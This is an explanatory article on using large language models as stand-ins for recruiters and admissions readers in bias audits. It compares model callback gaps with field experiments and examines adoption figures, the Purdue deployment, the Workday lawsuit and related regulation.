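# Language models as simulated decision makers in bias evaluations

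## What does it mean to use a language model as a simulated decision maker?

A simulated decision maker is a large language model (LLM) that researchers use in place of the person or software that normally decides on candidates, such as a recruiter, an admissions reader or screening software. An LLM is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes a reply to a written instruction called a prompt. In a typical bias study, researchers prompt the model to act as a recruiter and show it applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race, sex or other group. They then compare the model's decisions. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, and some from admissions.

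Using a language model as a simulated decision maker has practical appeal. Outsiders can rarely observe how a firm screens applicants, and ordinary employment data are not enough to determine whether the screening is fair. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) explain in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that employers see more of an applicant than any labour survey records, so two people who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to the firm. An experiment avoids this problem by controlling what the firm sees. Running an experiment on a model is also fast and cheap, and it doesn't take up employers' time with invented applicants.

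An LLM evaluator is an LLM prompted to score, rank, accept or reject candidates. Using one is a special case of "LLM-as-a-judge", the wider practice of having a model grade what a person would otherwise grade, often the output of other models. The evaluator becomes a simulated decision maker when a study uses its decisions to learn about a real decision process, called the target. Validity is how well the evaluator's decisions track the qualifications they are supposed to track. Fidelity is how closely they match the target's decisions in the respect that the study's claim depends on. An evaluator can have one without the other. For example, a model that exactly reproduced a prejudiced recruiter's decisions would have high fidelity but poor validity.

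### The paired audit before language models

Researchers test LLMs with paired audits, also called correspondence audits, in which two applications differ only in a signal of identity, usually a name. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) traces audits back to the American civil rights movement and to pairs of testers who differed in race but otherwise looked and behaved alike, and who sought the same job or home. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought this method had serious faults: training cannot make two people identical, testers know what the study is about and may act on it, and the cost keeps samples small. Using résumés instead of testers avoids most of these problems because the same résumé can carry either name.

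Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They chose first names whose frequency in Massachusetts birth records differed most by race, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many respondents did not identify them as African-American. They sent four résumés in response to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one from each pair to receive an African-American name.

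Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%. The callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applications that advance, was 3.2 percentage points. Because callbacks were rare overall, this gap made résumés with White names about 50% more likely to receive one. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names.

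In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the experiment on a far larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies through the firms' own hiring websites. They planned to send eight applications per job, in four pairs, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. This is two thirds of the 2004 gap in percentage points but less than a fifth of it as a proportion of the Black contact rate, largely because these applicants heard back much more often. Anyone comparing an LLM's gap with a human one therefore has to say which measure they are using.

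*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of fourteen language models, compares its results with a different figure for the same experiment, a gap of 1.6 points "within employers" that it attributes to Kline and colleagues. The 2.1 figure is the overall gap, but differences between employers do not distort it, because almost every job received as many Black names as white ones. When Kline and colleagues estimate the gap separately for each firm and average the results, they get 1.9 points. In their paper, 1.6 is one estimate of how much the gap varies from firm to firm, not of its average size. So 2.1 is the safer human benchmark. A model with a gap of 2.1 points would match people on that benchmark but would appear about a third more biased than people if compared with 1.6.

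Firms also varied widely around that average, so there is no single "human recruiter" to compare a model with. The standard deviation of the racial gap across firms was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the gap itself, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no average gap between men and women, but the standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. In a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) graded 97 of the employers and published their names.

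These audits are more limited than their fame suggests. They measure callbacks rather than job offers, some employers may overlook the name, and people with racially distinctive names may not be typical of their group. Researchers also disagree about what kind of discrimination a name effect is. Salinas and colleagues hold that audits identify the effect of a name and not of race, and so bear on what American law calls disparate impact, a practice that falls harder on one group without a sound justification. Kline and colleagues say that they measure disparate treatment, meaning that the employer treats a person differently because of perceived race. They have some evidence for this, because they could not detect that any first name did better than another within each race and sex, as one would expect if employers inferred little else from the name.

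### Moving the audit to a model

Researchers who use an LLM keep the basic design of the field experiment. They take a job posting, write matched profiles, assign the model a role in a prompt, require answers in a fixed format, and compare the answers pair by pair.

Suppose a job posting is for an administrative assistant, and two résumés list the same diploma, the same three years in an office and the same software. One has the name Emily Walsh and the other Lakisha Washington, both names from the 2004 experiment. The prompt can follow Gao and colleagues, who tell the model that it is an HR hiring manager, give it a posting and a single candidate, and require a one-word answer, "yes" for a phone screen or "no". The model receives each résumé in a separate request. Suppose it answers yes to Emily and no to Lakisha.

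That is a discordant pair, a matched pair with one acceptance and one rejection, and on its own it proves very little. Over 1,000 matched pairs, let b be the number in which only the White-named candidate passes and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer don't affect the gap, so the callback gap in percentage points is 100 × (b − c) / 1,000. With b = 40 and c = 20, the gap is 2 points. With b = 220 and c = 200, it is also 2 points, but there are so many discordant pairs in both directions that the difference of 20 could easily be luck. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test to distinguish such cases. It computes (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The first case gives 6.0 and the second 0.9.

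Experiments on a language model can match CVs more strictly than field experiments on employers. Field researchers cannot send an employer the same CV under two names without arousing suspicion, so they vary the other details at random, and their groups match only on average. Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, one of the early attempts to apply the method to a chatbot, points out that a model keeps no memory of the previous application if it receives each one in a separate request. The model cannot detect the experiment, and one candidate cannot affect the judgement of the next, so the CVs can be identical except for the name.

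Lippens ran his audit over about eight hours in June 2023. He paired each of 1,920 vacancies from the Flemish public employment service with 18 CVs, which made 34,560 combinations. The names on the CVs signalled nine ethnic identities and two sexes. The prompt, in Dutch, told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that it assisted in personnel selection and had to score from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite the candidate. CVs with Dutch names scored 1.0 to 2.4 points higher than those of every other group, and sex made no difference on average.

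His results also show that a model's answers can be hard to compare with human ones. Two thirds of all scores were either 50 or 70. With a pass mark of 50, ChatGPT would have invited 96.88% of the candidates, whereas human recruiters in comparable experiments respond positively to about 20%. If nearly everyone passes, callback rates can differ only slightly between groups, even if the model is biased. ChatGPT penalized Eastern European names most, while recruiters in field experiments penalize Arab, Middle Eastern and North African names most. White American names also scored about a point lower than Dutch names, which Lippens interprets as partly an effect of the prompt's language.

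Average scores differed more between names within a group than between groups. Two male Central African names averaged 62.6 and 69.7. Lippens cautions that some names came up too seldom for firm comparisons. Still, Kline and colleagues looked for such differences within groups among employers and did not detect them, so inferring how a group is treated from how one name is treated is less reliable for ChatGPT than for employers. An audit of ChatGPT with two or three names per group could reach a badly wrong conclusion about the groups.

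The signal can be a language listed on the résumé instead of a name. One experiment in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) changed only the "Languages" line of a neutral résumé, for jobs with no language requirement. The version with a Chinese-associated language had the highest win rate in all four models, though the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.008 to 0.133 depending on the model.

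Evaluators also choose the form of the answer, and this choice affects what they find. Salinas and colleagues ask for numbers, such as an initial salary offer, because a yes or no hides any difference too small to change the decision. They suspect that this is why an earlier audit found no bias by race or gender. But a one-point difference in a score harms nobody if the real process only passes or rejects applicants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered replication in hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons survived statistical correction. Whether candidates were rated or ranked affected the results about as much as their names did.

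### One prompt, three targets

If the 1,000 Emily and Lakisha pairs produced the clearer of the two results, 40 against 20, researchers could base at least three different claims on that 2-point gap.

If an employer screens applicants with the same model and prompt as the evaluation, the system under test is the employer's own tool. The measured gap is then a direct finding about that tool, whether or not human recruiters would have done the same. Fidelity here means using the same model version, prompt, documents and pass mark as the employer, and a similar mix of applicants and jobs. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), who work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, audit candidate-matching software in a similar way. The ranking step in their pipeline converts the résumé and the job description into lists of numbers and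 orders candidates by how similar the two lists are, without simulating a recruiter. A chatbot in the role of a recruiter would be the wrong thing to test for such a product, and each retrained version needs a new audit.

Even in careful work of this kind, what is being evaluated can shift. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had LLMs rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district from 1 to 5, based on their résumés and interview transcripts. As far as the authors knew, the district used no such tool. They tested a system that an employer might plausibly build, so their results apply to that design and not to the district's hiring.

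Their study also shows why it helps to compare altered versions of the same file. When they compared the pass rates of the real groups, GPT-3.5 passed Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones at a pass mark of 5, and less often at 4. These estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not show whether a gap came from bias in the model or from differences in the groups' qualifications. So they made eight versions of each file, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. Across eight models, women then scored moderately higher than men, and minority candidates generally scored higher than White ones.

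That answers the question about names but leaves validity open. Gaebler and colleagues could report only that, on informal inspection, the top-rated candidates tended to have more experience and more polished answers. Even a null result would not have shown that the tool was unbiased. The models could infer race and sex accurately from files without names or pronouns, so bias could enter through information that a name swap leaves unchanged.

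Now suppose that no employer uses the model, and the researcher wants to know how human recruiters treat applicants with names like Emily and Lakisha. The model now stands in for recruiters, and its 2-point gap is not evidence about them until someone shows that its decisions resemble theirs. How close the resemblance has to be depends on the claim. If the claim is that recruiters favour White names, the model's gap only has to be in the same direction as theirs. If the claim is that they favour White names by 2 points, the gap also has to be the same size, and a model that invites 97% of applicants is poorly suited to estimating that. If the claim is about whether better credentials narrow the gap, the model has to respond to credentials as recruiters do within each group.

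Claims about employers in general are even harder to support, because one prompt with fixed settings simulates the same recruiter repeatedly. A model with no preference between men and women would match the average in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, but it would not reproduce the behavior of the firms that favored men or the firms that favored women.

A researcher may instead want to study a step that comes before the decision. Suppose a separate program condenses each résumé into a short summary for the recruiter. The researcher runs the two identical résumés through it under their two names, strips the names from the summaries, and passes the summaries to the LLM evaluator with the same yes/no prompt. If Emily's summary passes in 40 pairs where Lakisha's fails, and the reverse happens in 20, the summaries must differ in some way that affects a candidate's chances. The researcher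 uses the evaluator to measure how the summarising step affects the decisions of whoever reads the summaries in reality.

Researchers can measure some of that effect without an evaluator. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of LLM-written résumé summaries, compared sentence lengths across eight combinations of race and gender and found differences of less than 0.71 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), too small to matter in practice. It is harder to measure whether a summary's wording makes a candidate sound capable or merely willing, so for that researchers need a reader or a simulated one.

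For this purpose, the evaluator must react to differences in the text at least in the same direction as the real reader would. It does not have to match a recruiter's callback rate or racial bias. General strictness affects both summaries alike and does limited harm, unless the model is so strict or so lenient that no wording changes its answer. A preference for a certain kind of prose can affect the two summaries differently, because their prose is what differs. Yashwant and colleagues warn that when models from one family both write and score the résumés, the measured bias may partly reflect a preference for the family's own style, and they recommend using a different family for each task. The same precaution applies when an applicant writes the résumé with AI.

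## How much real screening is now done by generative models?

If employers already screen applicants with language models, a researcher who prompts one to play the recruiter may be studying a real type of evaluator rather than simulating one, and the model's resemblance to a human recruiter would matter much less. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) make this argument explicitly in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. They reason that because vendors build LLMs into their hiring systems and many LLMs are freely available, a simulation with open models could approximate the effect of the proprietary ones.

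Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Employers and other selectors now use general-purpose LLMs to screen applicants.
2. The model in the study resembles the models they use.
3. A model that treats groups unequally under the study's prompt also does so inside the product.

The number of applicants a finding could concern depends on how many employers use LLMs, but wider adoption doesn't make a study more faithful to real screening. We would learn little from a study of the wrong model even if every employer used an LLM. Fidelity depends on how closely the simulated decision resembles the real one and on whether results from a prompt carry over to a product, which depends on what the product puts around its model.

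### Where the 90% figure comes from

The usual evidence for wide adoption is a claim that about 90% of employers screen applicants automatically. *Screening In* (2026), an article by the recruitment vendor VONQ, puts the current share of employers that automatically filter or rank applicants at "more than 90%" and concludes that early AI screening is the default. The World Economic Forum article *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), which recommends one company's AI interviewer, also presents the figure as current.

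The number comes from *Hidden Workers*, a report that Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture published in September 2021. For the report, Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the survey cannot have counted employers who used it or its successors.

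People also quote the famous figure without its denominator. It is the share of employers who used "their" recruitment management system to filter or rank applicants, 94% for middle-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill ones. Only 63% of the employers surveyed had such a system, which is software that helps recruiters advertise jobs, find candidates and score them. If the figure is a share of that 63%, as the wording suggests, then about 58% or 59% of all the employers surveyed screened applicants this way.

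Much of the screening was simple. Employers filtered on degrees, licences, keywords and years of experience, and 48% filtered out middle-skill candidates with an employment gap of more than six months, which software can detect by subtracting two dates. Fuller and colleagues describe applicant tracking systems as powered by AI and machine learning, so their 2020 figure covers any automation, from a fixed rule to a learned score. It is not a count of LLMs.

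The World Economic Forum article adds that about 88% of companies use some form of AI for initial screening. Fuller and colleagues also report a figure of 88%, but it is the share of employers who thought their own process screened out qualified high-skill candidates. The match may be a coincidence.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys do ask about AI, but their results vary widely. The lowest recent American figure comes from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional association, which found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, more than in any other part of human resources. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) reports that the survey covered more than 1,900 HR professionals. Recruiting includes writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews as well as screening résumés, so the share that screens with AI should be lower than 27%. SHRM's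 *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026) reports that 46% of organisations expect to use AI somewhere in human resources this year.

Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a résumé-building service. In the survey, 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% mentioned screening or ranking applications. If the 35% is a share of the AI users rather than of all respondents, it comes to about 28% of the sample.

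A survey by MyPerfectResume, another résumé builder, is hard to reconcile with this. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before any human review. That is nearly twice the share that reported any AI screening to Resume Genius. The respondents may have counted a rule that rejects applicants without a work permit as AI. Both companies sell help to anxious job seekers, so the dramatic numbers call for some caution.

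Other published figures fall between these or above them. *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026) cites figures of 45% in the United States and 43% in Japan for companies that have introduced AI tools into hiring. Wilson and Caliskan cite 98.4% for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and 51% for other firms. TechRadar's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* repeats a Reuters figure of more than four in five US employers. In the European Union, 20.0% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. The share using AI to hire cannot be higher unless many firms don't recognise the AI in software they have bought.

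An American applicant may also encounter AI more often than the 27% figure suggests, because it is a share of employers rather than of applications. In SHRM's figures, adoption reaches 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, and large employers receive far more applications than small ones.

However, employers that own a product with AI features don't always switch them on. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to receive and process applications. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figure of more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024, which they take from a Workday witness. That figure doesn't show how many applications AI scored. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026),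 a report on the company's court filings, gives Workday's count of employers in the plaintiffs' own declarations. Of these, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, so less than a fifth had done so. Workday has an interest in a low number, and these employers are not a random sample of its customers, but the count is based on actual settings rather than a manager's impression of what "AI" means.

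A reasonable guess is that roughly a quarter to a third of US employers screen with some kind of AI, with a higher share among the largest. How many of those tools contain an LLM is unknown, because none of these surveys separates LLMs from older software. The term "LLM-based" also covers different kinds of tools. The models that Wilson and Caliskan tested only measure how similar a résumé is to a job description, much as ManpowerGroup's matching software does, and don't produce written assessments.

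Generative evaluators are in use, though. The World Economic Forum article describes a fully conversational interviewer from the company micro1. In an experiment, researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI interview or conventional résumé ranking, and recruiters then chose whom to interview in person. Of the candidates from the AI interview, 53.12% succeeded in the human interview, compared with 28.57% of those from résumé ranking. This is favourable evidence on validity, but the article promotes the product. A real generative evaluator may also differ greatly from a model prompted to read one résumé and answer yes or no. The micro1 interviewer chooses its own questions, so applicants with equal résumés may face different tests.

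### One deployment, step by step

Outside hiring, the evidence on adoption consists mainly of single cases. An unusually well-documented one is the Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship at Purdue University, which places undergraduates in research projects with faculty. In earlier years, staff spent weeks recruiting and training graders, distributing the applications among them and reconciling their scores. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how an LLM took over the graders' work for the 2026 intake.

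The programme received about 3,000 applications. Before using the model, staff applied eligibility rules, including a grade average of at least 3.2, an interest in graduate school and a statement of purpose of at least 450 words. These rules removed about 60% of the applicants, more than any later step could, and left about 1,200 applications.

The staff then rewrote the scoring rubric. It has three headings, which are passion, clarity of purpose and resilience. Each heading has two scores from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 18. The 2024 version, written for human graders, used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm", which the model applied poorly. The new version uses criteria a reader can check, such as whether the applicant names a department or professor at Purdue.

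To set the model's strictness, the programme coordinator scored about three statements at each level (high, medium and low). The developers gave these to the model as examples and adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. The final prompt contained the whole rubric and one applicant's statement. The model had to give six scores, each with a rationale that covered good and bad points and quoted the statement in support.

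GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, processed all 1,200 statements overnight in about 4.6 hours, at a cost of $25, or roughly two cents per applicant. The coordinator then spent about four hours going through the results in order of total score, checking the quoted evidence, and flagging promising applicants for the final selection, which used further criteria.

Four hours for 1,200 applicants is an average of 12 seconds each, for statements of 500 to 2,000 words, so the coordinator cannot have read most of them in full. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that the model did not shortlist anyone and that human judgement remained central, but the model's scores determined whose file came up first, and the quotations it selected determined much of what the coordinator saw. The model could therefore have a large effect on who got through, even with no formal power to reject anyone.

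Nobody knows yet whether that effect was fair. The team compared the model's scores with human ones only informally and left an audit across groups of applicants to future work. They reasonably point out that human graders get tired and are inconsistent too, and that the model should be compared with the old process, but they have no measurements of that process either.

Under the 2024 version of the rubric, graders were to judge initiative by what an applicant's college made possible, so a student at a small liberal arts college could earn the top score with a self-driven project. The new version drops this allowance and requires opportunities outside the home institution for the top score. The change may well disadvantage students with less money or fewer contacts, whichever model does the scoring. A paired audit that swapped names would not detect this disadvantage.

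Such a tool costs two cents an applicant, so any office with a programmer can build one instead of buying a product. Individual recruiters can also paste a résumé into a chatbot without telling their employer, so company surveys will miss some of this use. The first premise is therefore true of some real screening, and probably of a growing amount, but no published figure supports the claim that LLMs do most of it.

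### Does the study's model resemble the one in use?

A researcher could closely reproduce Purdue's evaluator, because Aggarwal and colleagues name the model and publish the prompt, the rubric and the code, though not the scored examples. They also ran the same 1,200 statements through three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and for each applicant subtracted the lowest of the three totals from the highest. Where GPT-5.2 gave 13 or more out of 18, the average spread was about 2 points or less. Where it gave less than 10, the average spread was 4 points or more. Some of this comes from GPT-5-mini, which the team judged inadequate for the task, but GPT-4o was also more lenient or erratic with weak statements. An audit of GPT-4o would therefore have misjudged how GPT-5.2 treats weaker applicants, even with the right prompt.

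Outsiders can rarely examine commercial screening products because vendors treat them as trade secrets. Wilson and Caliskan note that independent researchers lack the access they would need to test these systems. They also cite an investigation that found developers' public statements often promised less bias but gave little evidence of how the products achieved it. Xu and colleagues explain that employers also keep their screening criteria confidential and don't publish résumés labeled with the screening decisions. Even if a vendor disclosed its model, outsiders would still not know what each customer had asked it to look for.

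The vendor may be unable to disclose the pass mark because each employer may set its own. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday's Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Each employer decides whether to turn the feature on and how to treat an applicant rated "fair". Two employers using the same software can therefore produce different callback gaps from identical scores. It is also unclear from the descriptions in the case whether an LLM does the matching.

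The results so far suggest that one LLM cannot stand in for another, even if both learned from much the same text. Wilson and Caliskan put 80 names on 554 résumés, used three open models to compare them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest 10% for each job. Résumés with White-associated names were favoured in 85.1% of their comparisons and those with Black-associated names in 8.6%. The chat models that Gaebler and colleagues tested generally favoured minority candidates. The two studies differ in models, task, documents and occupations, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. Someone who knows only that a product "uses an LLM" cannot tell which result to expect from it.

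The newest flagship model is also not always the best stand-in. Xu and colleagues propose that companies run small open models on their own machines, so that applicants' personal data stays within the company. Their system shows the model a few sample résumés and tells it to act as a veteran adviser on graduate recruitment in Japan, where employers judge potential from open-ended answers more than from experience. With this prompting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat OpenAI's GPT-5-nano in several tests and the stronger GPT-5-mini in one. The proposal doesn't show what companies actually do, but it supports Wilson and Caliskan's decision to study open models and adds another design that researchers would have to cover.

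The argument from real-world use is therefore strongest for a study that copies a known deployment. For an undisclosed product, researchers can only test many models and designs and check whether the gap at least keeps the same direction. When it doesn't, as here, employers' use of LLMs is no reason to prefer one study's gap to another's.

### The legal position

The Workday case matters beyond its parties because courts can force a vendor to open its records. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used its software. The court let his disparate impact claim proceed but, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports, rejected his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 the judge also let claims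 under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

Workday and the plaintiffs disagree about whether there is one tool to test, which matters to any audit. The District Court held in 2025 that the effect of Workday's recommendation system on older applicants was a common question, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. It applied a lenient standard for that early stage. In November 2026 Workday asked it to reconsider. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argues that two different companies built the three disputed features with different training data, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data handed over contains no ages. The plaintiffs have asked to bring race, sex, age and disability claims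 as class actions. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The audit looks for adverse impact, meaning a selection rate for one group well below that of the most selected group. The summary gives rates and ratios but no information about the prompt. Wilson and Caliskan identify a larger gap in the law, which is that firms using AI alongside human decision makers can be exempt, and the firms themselves judge whether they are. A New York employer with Purdue's arrangement might be exempt on that ground. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports fines of up to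 $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the law's enforcement.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but the relevant duties have not started. It classes AI for recruitment and for admission to education as high-risk, and it requires providers to manage risks, check their data for bias, document the system and allow for human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring and admissions tools. Even then, providers will have to share the detailed documentation with regulators but not with the public.

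## How closely do LLM evaluators match human recruiters?

The most direct way to test how closely a model matches human recruiters is to give both the same applications and compare their decisions. Most researchers take the easier approach of running the model alone and comparing its callback gap with one already measured in a field experiment on employers.

### Fourteen models and one human benchmark

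Gao and colleagues did this on a large scale, using 6,006 American entry-level job postings from a mix of firms similar to that in Kline and colleagues' experiment. They wrote four matched pairs of profiles for each posting, or 24,024 pairs in all. Fourteen models from eight developers judged every profile with one word, yes or no. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time, and switched off the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before they reply. The models saw the firm, job title, location and date of each posting but not the duties or requirements, so they had less information than a recruiter would.

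The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among employers. McNemar's statistic is (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

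None of the thirteen later models reproduced it. In the table, a plus sign means the model favoured White-named or male candidates, and "ns" marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The share advanced comes from the race test. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.

| Evaluator | Released | Share advanced | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
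|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers (Kline and colleagues) | – | 24% | +2.1 | no average gap |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 ns | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 ns | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 ns |
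| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 ns | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 ns | +0.11 ns |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

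Nine of the later models favoured Black-named candidates and four had no significant racial gap. The gaps for two of the nine, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models at once. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women.

Retraining can undo a match between a model and human screeners, so a match is established only for the version that someone checked. If a researcher had been satisfied with how GPT-3.5-turbo matched the field data in 2023 and moved to GPT-4o-mini a year later, the racial gap would have changed sign, even with the same developer, prompt and design.

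Even GPT-3.5-turbo's original match with employers was narrow. It approved 91% of profiles, whereas employers contacted about 24% of applicants. Its racial gap was therefore only about 2.4% of its Black callback rate, compared with 9% among employers. It also favoured men by nearly two percentage points, while employers showed no average gender gap. Claude 3 Haiku's approval rate of 25% was the closest to that of employers, but it had no significant racial gap and favoured women more than any other model did. No model in the panel matched employers on both race and gender.

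A gap near zero can also hide many pairs in which the two candidates got different decisions. GPT-oss-120b advanced only the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named one in 1,421, so the two groups came out about even. But it advanced only about 3,100 White-named candidates in total, a pass rate of 13%, and more than two fifths of them would have failed with the other name in their pair. The published totals don't show whether particular names caused this or whether almost any small change would have changed the decision. The same model advanced 45% of profiles in the gender test, which used the same prompt and postings, and Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

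### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest post-training as the explanation. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. In post-training, its developer then trains it to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. On their account, the models learned the pro-White pattern in human writing during the first stage, and developers' later efforts pushed them past neutral and, in some cases, back towards it.

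This is plausible, but they did not test it. The panel has only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so an apparent change between generations could be a peculiarity of that model. Model size also confounds the comparison. The small Llama model had a gap of −3.01 points, while the large one, released four months later, had almost none. Gao and colleagues point out that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, as one would expect if the same kind of training affected both. However, the correlation calculated from their published gaps is only about 0.3, and it disappears when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. A proper test would compare the same model before and after post-training, which is possible where a developer publishes both versions.

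Some supporting evidence comes from outside hiring. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, reran published psychology and management experiments with a model in place of the participants. In each experiment, people had read a scenario and answered questions about it. The researchers gave the model the original materials where they could and applied the original statistical analysis. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 repeated 154 experiments. Where people had shown a significant main effect (the average effect of changing one factor), GPT-4 showed a significant effect in the same direction 76% of the time (317 of 417). For interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, it did so 47% of the time (39 of 83). Whether better credentials help White applicants more than Black applicants is a question about an interaction, so success on main effects is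 weak evidence that a model can answer it.

The published version covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the three models replicated 73% to 81% of main effects. That is good by the standards of psychology, where one well-known attempt to repeat published studies with new human participants succeeded in well under half of cases.

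Replication rates are lower than average on the topics that bias researchers care about. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a drop from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. In the first version of the study they cite, effects that involved race or ethnicity were less likely to replicate and more likely to come out in the opposite direction. Effects that involved gender were not detectably worse than others, so race may account for much of the drop. Cui and colleagues blame post-training, as Gao and colleagues do, and Tsinghua University reports that the models tended to pick ethically "safe" answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. This is consistent with models declining to discriminate where people do, but here too nobody compared models before and after post-training.

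Post-training can also make models behave more like people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested eleven models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management. Models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, reproduced the human results better than those without it. Larger models also did better, with the smallest Qwen model failing on six of the nine experiments and the largest replicating seven. The same training could plausibly make a model's stock orders more human while making its responses to applicants' names less so. A good record in other experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model will match human recruiters in a hiring audit.

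### Effects that people do not show

The models in the study by Cui and colleagues also produced significant effects in 68% to 83% of cases where the original participants had shown none, depending on the model. For a bias audit, this is at least as worrying as the missed effects, because a researcher could report discrimination that no human screener practises.

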